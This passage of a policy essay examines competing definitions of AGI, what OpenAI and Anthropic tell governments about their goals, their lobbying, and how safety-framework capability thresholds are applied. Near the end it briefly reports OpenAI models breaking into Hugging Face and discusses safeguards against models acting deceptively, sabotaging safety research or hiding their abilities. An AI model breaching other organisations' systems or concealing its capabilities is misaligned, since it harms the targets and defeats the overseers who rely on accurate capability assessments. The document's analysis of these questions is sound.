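The profit test, in the wording that Willison quotes from The Information, requires systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, so a convincing forecast might have satisfied it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit target as an addition to a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. On that account, a very profitable but limited chatbot would not have been enough. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) asks how an AI system, rather than the company selling it, would "generate" a profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure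 because narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions.

### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because Brockman linked it to an "AGI era" and OpenAI and outsiders have published many results for it. The most disputed result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and win. People can solve all of them.

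*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two main scores. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it selected. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, in a setup that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long sessions. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in that setup, 34 points above its best standard score.

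In the standard setup, Astra kept its notes after every move but lost reasoning that a human player would remember, so the comparison with people was arguably unfair to it. Business Standard overstated this when it wrote that the setup strips out the model's memory after every move.

Which score counts depends on what one thinks the test measures. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its developer has built in, which favours the 99.9% score. They acknowledge the drawback that a model will then seem more intelligent whenever someone writes better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

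Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that TNW made the same comparison, says Sol's score came from the standard setup. On that setup Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI had explained in July how much the setup matters, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

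Astra's results on practical work are lower. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests a model's ability to automate multi-step workflows, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for Sol.

These results do not show that Astra is AGI by the Charter definition. OpenAI's published scores for OSWorld and AutomationBench compare Astra with other models rather than with workers, so they are weak evidence of whether it outperforms people. Its 41.4% score on AutomationBench does suggest that it still struggles with many long workflows. Business Standard reasonably concludes that Astra comes closer than any earlier OpenAI model to the autonomy part of the definition, because it can do long tasks largely by itself once given a goal.

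The Levels of AGI scale gives no definite answer. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which puts it far above the median skilled adult in that subject. Its AutomationBench score can't be placed on the scale because OpenAI gives no figure for skilled adults on the same workflows. A grader who chose mostly mathematics and puzzles might rate Astra "Competent" or better, but one who chose office workflows would first need that figure.

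Under the psychometric definition the answer is almost certainly no. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 rather than Astra, but the arithmetic sets a limit. If Astra still scores zero on long-term memory storage, it cannot exceed 90% however well it does elsewhere:

- 10 abilities × 10% − 10% for memory storage = 90%

In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. A lenient grader might give it some points for that, but Hendrycks and colleagues probably would not, because they regard long contexts and external search as ways to compensate for a missing ability.

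Astra's benchmark scores have no bearing on the profit test, because whether it has "the ability to generate" $100 billion depends on future sales. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Since April 2026, no contract has required anyone to decide whether Astra passes the test.

None of the four definitions clearly classifies Astra as AGI, so they give more similar results for Astra than complaints about vagueness suggest. The Charter definition still requires evidence that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, while the psychometric definition still requires a lasting memory. OpenAI could therefore satisfy one definition and make no progress on another. A later model that outperformed professionals at most kinds of paid work but still couldn't learn from experience would be AGI under the Charter definition but score no more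 than 90% under the psychometric one.

Saying clearly that AGI has arrived requires a looser definition. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when AI systems began to have language. He regards generality and level of intelligence as separate, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were not very good. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, disagrees. He has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

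ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In OpenAI's setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended.

Some people say, without defining AGI, that it has arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after Astra's launch, and the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* faults both. Marcus is another co-author of the psychometric definition, but in this dispute he relied on ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence.

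Altman's complaint is therefore accurate when the question is whether AGI has arrived. Whether it also excuses a company from saying what it is trying to build is a separate question.

### Critics of the term outside the companies

Toner says the confusion has grown because AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so it may meet the various definitions of AGI years apart. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, it would have met them at roughly the same time. She compares AGI to a cloud, which is useful for pointing out a direction from far away but not once you are inside it. She thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

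Her alternatives to "AGI" would not help a company that wanted less attention. She thinks people who expect AI to transform society should name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. For AI far beyond today's, she accepts "superintelligence". That term is also vague, but she thinks it still works because such systems are so different from current ones.

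Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They object to AGI as a goal as well as to the word. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, and three of them bear directly on the companies' defence:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People who share a word assume that they share a goal. Two laboratories could both say they are building AGI and have quite different systems in mind.
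- **Goal lottery.** Researchers adopt a goal because of money, luck or fashion rather than its merits. OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work is one of their examples.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

The other three concern weak science, the pretence that technical goals involve no political choices, and the exclusion of some communities from setting goals. They propose that researchers pursue several specific goals and let more people help choose them. They think disagreement over AGI reflects conflicting values, which a better definition would not remove. That is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because their equal weights are themselves a choice about which abilities matter. They concede that other weights could be reasonable.

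Two of the sixteen authors work at Google, but most are at universities, nonprofits or smaller companies, and they criticise the industry's incentives. Toner once sat on OpenAI's board and has no evident reason to make excuses for the company. Their agreement with Altman shows that his complaint has merit, even if it also suits him. But they want developers to be more specific about their aims, so Altman cannot cite them to justify being vaguer about his.

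### Who benefits from the vagueness

Aguilera Briones argues that the lack of a definition serves those who use the term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions by what they count and scores them as low, partial or high on five criteria. These include whether a test could settle whether a system qualifies, whether the definition specifies the people AI is compared with, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. No definition scores high on all five, and the Charter's definition scores partial on each.

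A separate audit records who wrote each definition of AGI, who may change it, who certifies whether it has been met, and who gains from that verdict. OpenAI wrote the definition in its Charter and can revise it internally without disclosing how.

Economic definitions of AGI like the Charter's let a company tell one audience that AGI is distant, which helps it limit regulation, and another that it is close, which helps it raise money. An executive could truthfully tell a senator that AI still can't do most jobs and, in the same week, tell an investor that it already does much of the company's programming. The senator and the investor would come away with different ideas of how near AGI is.

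Fletcher and Khan reach a similar view and call the companies' definitions "political instruments". They suggest that the profit test and the later requirement for expert verification may have rewarded OpenAI and Microsoft for postponing a declaration of AGI or keeping their models' capabilities ambiguous.

Aguilera Briones, who did all the scoring alone, says other people still need to test the method and does not infer a motive from a benefit. Neither paper identifies a case in which a company changed its definition to influence a regulator.

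The argument also fits Tegmark's accusation less well than it first appears to, because a company that benefits from vagueness should want to keep the vague word. The argument better explains why Brockman still talks about AGI while calling it a "spiritual concept" than why Altman told CNBC that the term was not very useful.

### Whether vagueness excuses silence

Suppose the companies are right that AGI is a vague term. A critic can still reply that this doesn't excuse them from saying what they are building:

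1. A vague term still has clear cases.
2. A company can state a precise aim when it wants to.
3. So vagueness is a reason to replace the word "AGI", but not to stay silent about the aim.

Clear cases are easy to find. Fletcher and Khan observe that Google's search engine has been better than any person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody calls it AGI. At the other extreme, a system that did all kinds of work better than the best professionals and kept learning would meet the Charter's definition and reach the higher levels of DeepMind's scale. It would very likely pass the psychometric test too. It could fail only the profit test, for instance if OpenAI gave it away.

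A company that says it wants superintelligence is aiming at the clear end of this range. It may not be able to say exactly when it will reach AGI, but it can say that it intends to go well past that point. Toner would answer that someone who hears "AGI" today may picture something that already exists. That is a good reason to add a short description, such as the one she suggests, "AI that's far more capable than what we have today".

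A company can state its goals precisely, as OpenAI did when it said it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That target specifies a date and the work the AI would do, and it closely resembles the first milestone on Toner's list. Hendrycks and colleagues define such a system separately from AGI, as "Recursive AI", meaning AI that conducts the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input. OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

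Even this target is ambiguous. In the same document, OpenAI describes AI systems that help its researchers test ideas and "iterate alongside us", which sounds more like an assistant than a replacement, while "recursive AI" would need no researchers at all. A regulator would want to know which of the two OpenAI expects by March 2028, since people can check an assistant's work before it becomes part of the next model. But the target is still far easier to check than "AGI", and OpenAI announced it openly. A regulator worried about losing control of AI may well find it more alarming than "AGI", the term OpenAI is accused of avoiding.

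The reply works best against a company that has a definite internal target but stops using the word "AGI" without replacing it. But Altman usually replaces it with "superintelligence", which is no more precise, so he can't credibly say he switched terms to be more precise.

The argument works less well against a company without a definite target. Some developers may just train a better model each year and sell it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would criticise them for postponing the question of what the models are for, but developers who haven't answered that question can't be hiding their answer. OpenAI has a definite target, but that doesn't show that other developers do.

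A precise goal can also be incomplete. An automated researcher is a means of building something else, and a company could discuss it without saying what it wants the researcher to build. If a senator asked about AGI and the company described only research software, the answer would be accurate but would address a narrower question than the senator asked.

Replacing the word "AGI" also creates a problem when a promise depends on it, as OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a rival does. If OpenAI described its goal more clearly but didn't restate the promise in the new terms, its commitment would be weaker.

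## What the companies tell governments

OpenAI tells governments what it is building through testimony and written submissions. If it were hiding its goals from potential regulators, these would likely be vaguer than its public statements, such as Altman's essays. They are mostly no vaguer about AGI, though OpenAI was slower to mention superintelligence in them.

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, three months before he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he called AGI "weakly defined" but gave a definition in much the same words as in his February essay, *Three Observations*. He said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He also reminded the committee that Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was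 probably 10 to 100 years away.

Altman volunteered to senators a deadline for AGI less than four years away. If he had wanted them to ignore AGI, he could have stopped at "weakly defined" or repeated Brockman's old range. This is the strongest piece of evidence against Tegmark's charge, because Tegmark had this speaker, company and year in mind.

The written testimony, however, doesn't mention superintelligence. His January and June essays, published before and after the hearing, both presented superintelligence as OpenAI's aim, but the senators read only about the smaller goal. A critic could fairly call that downplaying. But *Three Observations*, which he wrote for the general public, left out superintelligence too. The testimony also reuses much of that essay's argument about the pace of progress, so whoever drafted it may have started from the essay.

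Altman also wrote far less about danger than about benefits. He acknowledged in one sentence that the capabilities behind AGI would create new risks, then said in the next that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly. Much of the rest of the four pages is about upcoming products and the data centres they will need.

### Counting the words

OpenAI had been just as direct with the White House two months earlier, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, replied that the American AI sector was approaching AGI and that China was determined to overtake it by 2030 (Lehane, 2025). He used the term AGI four times in the five-page cover letter but never in the ten pages of proposals that follow. So he gave AGI as a reason to adopt OpenAI's proposals but didn't propose anything for the government to do about AGI itself.

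OpenAI posted a public summary the same day, and one sentence appears in both texts with different wording. Lehane asked officials to protect people's freedom "to access and benefit from AGI". In the public version, OpenAI (2025) asked for the freedom to benefit from "AI as it advances". Tegmark accused the company of naming AGI in private and avoiding it where regulators might hear, but here OpenAI used the plainer term with the government and the softer one with the public. The public page links to the full submission, so the company wasn't hiding the term, and it is impossible to tell which version came first. Still, it is rare to find two versions of a sentence that differ in exactly this term, and the difference is evidence against Tegmark's accusation.

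Lehane (2025) sent the White House a second submission that October, two months after Altman's CNBC remark. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, along with tax credits, faster permits and money for training. He used the term "artificial general intelligence" only when quoting OpenAI's mission statement, which he did twice.

By 2026 OpenAI was using the word "superintelligence" with policymakers too. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper of policy ideas that OpenAI published that April, warns that "as we move toward superintelligence", incremental changes to policy won't be enough. The paper also calls the promise of superintelligence "extraordinary", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says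 AI superintelligence is so big* that the company wants the world to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday, and that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

In a public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) went back to the term "AGI" and did not mention superintelligence. But it asked Congress for a federal framework that would prioritize monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, would have to test the most capable ones. A company trying to hide the goal of recursive self-improvement would probably not ask the government to monitor progress towards it. The agenda leaves out OpenAI's forecast, though, made public the same month, that this stage would arrive by March 2028.

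The table shows how often each term appears in OpenAI's testimony, its two submissions, the public summary and the agenda. The count for "AGI" includes "artificial general intelligence", and "powerful AI" is Anthropic's term.

| Document | Length | "AGI" | "Superintelligence" | "Powerful AI" | Where AGI appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, submission of March 2025 | 15 pages | 4 | 0 | 0 | Cover letter only |
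| OpenAI, public summary, same day | Web page | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Altman, Senate testimony, May 2025 | 4 pages | 7 | 0 | 0 | Mission, definition, forecast, benefits and risks |
| Lehane, submission of October 2025 | 11 pages | 2 | 0 | 0 | Mission statement only |
| OpenAI, policy agenda, June 2026 | Web page | 3 | 0 | 0 | Mission statement only |

Tegmark could find some support in these documents. Before August 2025, Lehane and Altman made claims about AGI to officials, including when it would arrive. After August, the term appears only in OpenAI's existing mission statement. But the October submission is mostly about electricity and factories, and in the April paper OpenAI announced a bigger goal than AGI. Five documents from one company are also too few to establish a trend.

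Anthropic used the same vocabulary with the government as with the public. It sent the White House its recommendations on 6 March 2025 and, in announcing them, predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 and would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines (Anthropic, 2025). Both the term and the comparison come from an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

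Developers also speak to governments through joint bodies, which may choose blander words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, describes its work in *FMF Response* (2025) as the secure development and deployment of "frontier AI systems". "Frontier" describes a model relative to others of its time, not what its developer hopes to build next. Officials can learn more about a company's goal from that company's own submission.

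### Opposing a rule and changing a position

A company can tell lawmakers exactly what it is building and still fight every law they propose for it. Lehane did both in one sentence of his March 2025 letter, where he asked that people be free to benefit from AGI without "layers of laws and bureaucracy" in the way. Critics often treat such lobbying as evidence of concealment, but three kinds of conduct need to be kept apart:

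- **Hiding a goal** means keeping officials from learning what the company is trying to build.
- **Opposing a rule** means arguing that a law should be narrower or should not exist.
- **Changing a position** means supporting a policy at one time and rejecting it at another.

Opposing a rule or changing a position may be selfish or cynical, but neither requires officials to be wrong about the goal.

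In Brussels, OpenAI has mainly lobbied against a rule. In 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of what the company told officials. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees said they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company argued, though it conceded that people could use the model for high-risk purposes.

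The company also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed generative AI as high-risk if its output could falsely appear authentic and human-made. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to lighten the burden on large AI providers, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

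OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the overview, that the Act had changed a great deal since September 2022, and that the company had spoken publicly about how the technology was advancing. The reply is reasonable, though incomplete. EU officials could easily have known that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, because the company had announced this in its Charter four years earlier.

OpenAI may still have downplayed the danger of its future models in the white paper. It gave GPT-3 as its example, but it objected to a rule that would cover "all our general purpose AI systems" by default, including much more capable successors. If its staff already believed that the next models would be dangerous by themselves, the example was misleading. Proving that would take internal risk assessments from 2022, and Perrigo's documents record only what OpenAI told officials.

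The white paper is also the only one of these OpenAI documents that the company did not publish itself. Both of Lehane's submissions carry a notice approving them for public release, and Altman's testimony was for a public hearing. Journalists will read such documents, so candour in them is weak evidence that the company is candid in private meetings.

Sam Altman changed his position on licensing. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away". Two years later he told senators that requiring the government to approve models in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good". He added that he had become more afraid of policy going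 too far as he learned more about how the world works.

Tech Brew points out that another party had taken power in the meantime and that Congress had become preoccupied with beating China. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have told each set of politicians what they wanted to hear. Either way, he did it publicly. He called an approval requirement "disastrous" at the same hearing where he forecast AGI within Trump's term, so the senators could compare the two statements and ask why such a powerful technology should need no approval.

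California's SB 53, a 2025 law, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The request came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident that existing disclosure rules did not cover. OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack but leaves out many other dangers. For example, it would not cover a model that learned to speed up AI research unless the model also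 broke into someone's systems.

Nathan Calvin, who has tracked how OpenAI dealt with SB 53, found its claim to have supported the bill "a little funny". But he welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised to hear that a model can be dangerous before its release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider described a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. On that reading, OpenAI is exaggerating its models' abilities to lawmakers rather than playing them down.

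Through all these changes OpenAI kept asking for a federal law that would override state rules on the most advanced models, but it offered more in return over time. In March 2025 Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and receive protection from laws like SB 1047. In October he again tied the protection to voluntary partnership, this time with CAISI. By June 2026 OpenAI supported overriding state laws only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", including required evaluations by CAISI. Two months later Lehane wanted mandatory national safety standards that included a way to pause development, The Next Web reports. OpenAI seems to have been bargaining over the terms of its regulation, and it had told the government what it was trying to build.

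### What studies of submissions and hearings found

A few documents from one company can mislead, so research on larger collections is useful. In the most relevant study, Harvard's *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed all 10,068 published responses to the White House's request for ideas on the AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely, including 16 from large technology companies, and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assign each of the 10,068 responses up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

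After discarding 485 responses as off-topic, unserious or too vague, they had 9,583:

- 16 from "Big Tech", which included OpenAI and Anthropic
- 249 from smaller technology firms and venture capital investors
- 9,318 from "civil society", a category that also took in individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside technology

An OpenAI model, used to check Gemini, agreed with it about 99% of the time on the type of organisation, which is unsurprising since the instructions listed the 16 big companies by name. The two models agreed about 85% of the time on outlook. That is less reassuring, but for the 16 big companies the close reading matters more than the software.

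Carvão and colleagues describe OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, who treat regulation as an obstacle to speed. They conclude that accelerationists like OpenAI "downplay safety in favor of rapid deployment". Anthropic argued that the government should require developers to test their systems if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security, but the rest of the industry said little about safety.

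That finding concerns danger and regulation rather than goals. The six labels don't record whether a company told the government what it was trying to build, so a developer that repeatedly announced superintelligence could receive the same label as one that never mentioned it. Carvão and colleagues quote Lehane's phrase about "layers of laws and bureaucracy" to show OpenAI's dislike of regulation, but they leave out the first half of his sentence, where he named AGI.

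Researchers have studied congressional hearings less systematically. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

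Leach complains that the witnesses promised too much. In May 2023, Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, though he said its current systems could not. Senators repeated such hopes without that qualification. These senators had certainly heard that the industry was heading toward AGI. At a later hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

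Leach gives representative quotations rather than counts, so readers can't tell how common each belief was. The paper also gives industry's share as "ten of sixteen" participants, although 21 people testified. Leach goes too far in concluding that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited the power of the companies building it. At that first hearing, Altman proposed an agency that could revoke a developer's licence, which would do at least one of those things.

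Companies might also influence officials by giving them more technical material than they can review, a tactic scholars call "information capture". Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short attachments, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

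Businesses cited less than most other groups. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over what regulators know.

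Many businesses in the sample don't develop frontier models, and counting citations can't reveal what a company left out. Omissions matter more than volume to the question of hidden goals, because only the developer knows its internal plans and test results. Lehane's March 2025 letter shows how little evidence an official may receive. The four footnotes on its opening page support statements about ChatGPT's users, parents and students. He cited nothing for the claim that America's AI sector is approaching AGI, so the government learned the goal but had no evidence from him to judge how close it was.

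### Brakel's and ControlAI's charges

Mark Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In his April 2025 talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel (2025) accused AI companies' lobbyists of distracting officials with minor issues, presenting any American regulation as surrender to China, and trying to stop states from acting.

His example of distraction was that OpenAI had "made a lot of noise" about a tax credit for training people to install heating and air conditioning in data centres. The submission OpenAI had sent the month before does not support this. Lehane mentioned such technicians twice, in a passage about training on page 13. He proposed letting families use education savings plans to pay for the courses, which is a tax break but not a tax credit. OpenAI's most contentious request, to override state AI laws, was the first proposal, seven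 pages earlier. The company may have talked more about air conditioning in meetings.

Lehane's October submission fits the charge better, since three of its four numbered parts concern manufacturing, energy and workers. But these topics are a distraction only if OpenAI raised them to draw attention away from something else. The company needed electricians and power stations because it had committed to $500 billion of data centres that would draw 10 gigawatts. The United States added 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and Lehane wanted it to add about twice that every year. An official could learn more about the scale of the industry's ambitions from that figure than from another mention of AGI.

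The charge that companies exaggerate is partly right. Lehane warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have free access to data and American ones cannot rely on fair use. But Brakel's claim that companies treat any government action as surrender is too broad. Lehane's letter asks for export controls, and Anthropic's submission accepts compulsory testing under some conditions.

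Brakel was right that companies complain of a "fragmented regulatory environment" when they mean that states might pass their own laws. Carvão and colleagues quote a public submission in which Google uses that phrase to ask for federal rules that override state laws on frontier models, and they found similar requests in public submissions from Meta and OpenAI.

Brakel objected that the companies discuss massive risks on podcasts but talk about ventilation engineers in Washington, and he wanted the two accounts brought closer together. He did not accuse them of hiding AGI. Altman's testimony two weeks later supports Brakel's objection on risk, which Altman covered in a couple of sentences, but not on the goal of AGI, since Altman gave a deadline for reaching it.

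The campaign group ControlAI has collected what it considers contradictions between AI companies' words and deeds. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* lists four for Anthropic and four for OpenAI. The valuations it gives, $18.4 billion for Anthropic and $80 billion for OpenAI, show that the list is well out of date. Sorting the eight entries by the kind of conduct they describe gives this result:

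| Kind of conduct | Entries | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing a rule | 4 | Anthropic's lobbying on penalties, enforcement, and testing and auditing, mainly in California; OpenAI's lobbying in the EU |
| Changing a position or breaking a commitment | 2 | Anthropic releasing a model that it called better than its rivals' after saying it would not advance the state of the art; OpenAI considering becoming a for-profit company |
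| Making AI's effects sound smaller | 2 | Altman naming milder fears than before; Altman predicting that AGI will change the world less than people think |
| Hiding a goal | 0 | |

Half of the list therefore shows companies opposing particular rules. A company can do that because it thinks a bill is badly written, while still believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. The California entries appear to refer to SB 1047, and they are incomplete. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

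The entry about Anthropic's new model is the list's closest example of a hidden goal, because the company did something it had said it would not do. Anthropic may have misdescribed its aim, if it was already planning to overtake its rivals when it made the statement, or it may have changed its mind later. ControlAI doesn't date the statement or the model, so its list doesn't show which happened.

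ControlAI's two entries about Altman are the most relevant to downplaying. He once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and he later said that AGI would "change the world much less than we think". ControlAI does not record which audience heard the later statement. In May 2025, Altman wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee that AGI would be "the most powerful tool ever created", but he did not repeat the "lights out" warning.

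## What companies report about their models, and what outsiders found

A government that knows what a developer wants to build still has to find out how close the developer is. Understating a model's abilities makes that harder. It can also have a more direct effect than renaming a goal, because developers' own rules and some laws impose duties once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A company that reports a result just below that level can delay those duties.

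### How a capability threshold works

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two risk levels, "High" and the more severe "Critical", and covers areas including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI has promised not to release a model it rates High until safeguards against the risk are in place.

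Applying a threshold takes four steps:

1. The company describes a level of ability in words.
2. Its staff choose tests that should reveal whether a model has reached that level.
3. Senior staff read the results and decide.
4. If they decide that the model has crossed the threshold, the company applies the safeguards.

A company can understate what its model can do at any of the first three steps without reporting a false number. It can word the threshold narrowly, choose tests that miss the model's strongest abilities, or interpret an unclear result in its own favour. Honest staff can make the same choices by mistake, so the outcome alone isn't enough to tell whether the understatement was deliberate.

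Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold based on the speed of research rather than a particular skill. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and points out that the company can change it at any time.

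Developers usually judge their own models because they hold the unreleased versions, training records and internal test results. They also write the thresholds. Steven Adler has said that companies should not grade their own homework, and The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that they set the grading standards too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bans misleading statements about compliance, but leaves them much freedom over what the frameworks contain.

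### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more cautious in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, where it wrote that it was treating the model as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

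According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company guarded against people misusing the model by training it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and by setting up monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework also calls for protection against the model itself going rogue, for example by acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before the release.

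OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the system card that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But the company also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

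OpenAI lacked conclusive evidence about whether the model had crossed the thresholds for cyber ability and autonomy. It assumed that the model had crossed the first but not the second, and the second assumption spared it the disputed safeguards. The negative proxy tests gave it some grounds for that assumption, but the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

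In the introduction to the same system card, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI added that users can steer the model while it works, and a model doing a long task under supervision is not working independently. A customer who read the introduction and a regulator who read the section on autonomy could still form quite different ideas of the model.

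OpenAI's defence is weaker because it clarified its framework at the same time as it released the model that benefited from the clarification. If it had changed the framework first, outsiders could have objected to the new rule before any model depended on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

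The two sides disagree about how to read a rule. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex was more autonomous than it said, as downplaying would require. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or ruling appears to have followed.

A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High, and outside experts asked whether its models had reached Critical. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the break-in did not count, OpenAI had to explain much more about "how this threshold works". Fortune also reported a more cautious reading, that the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

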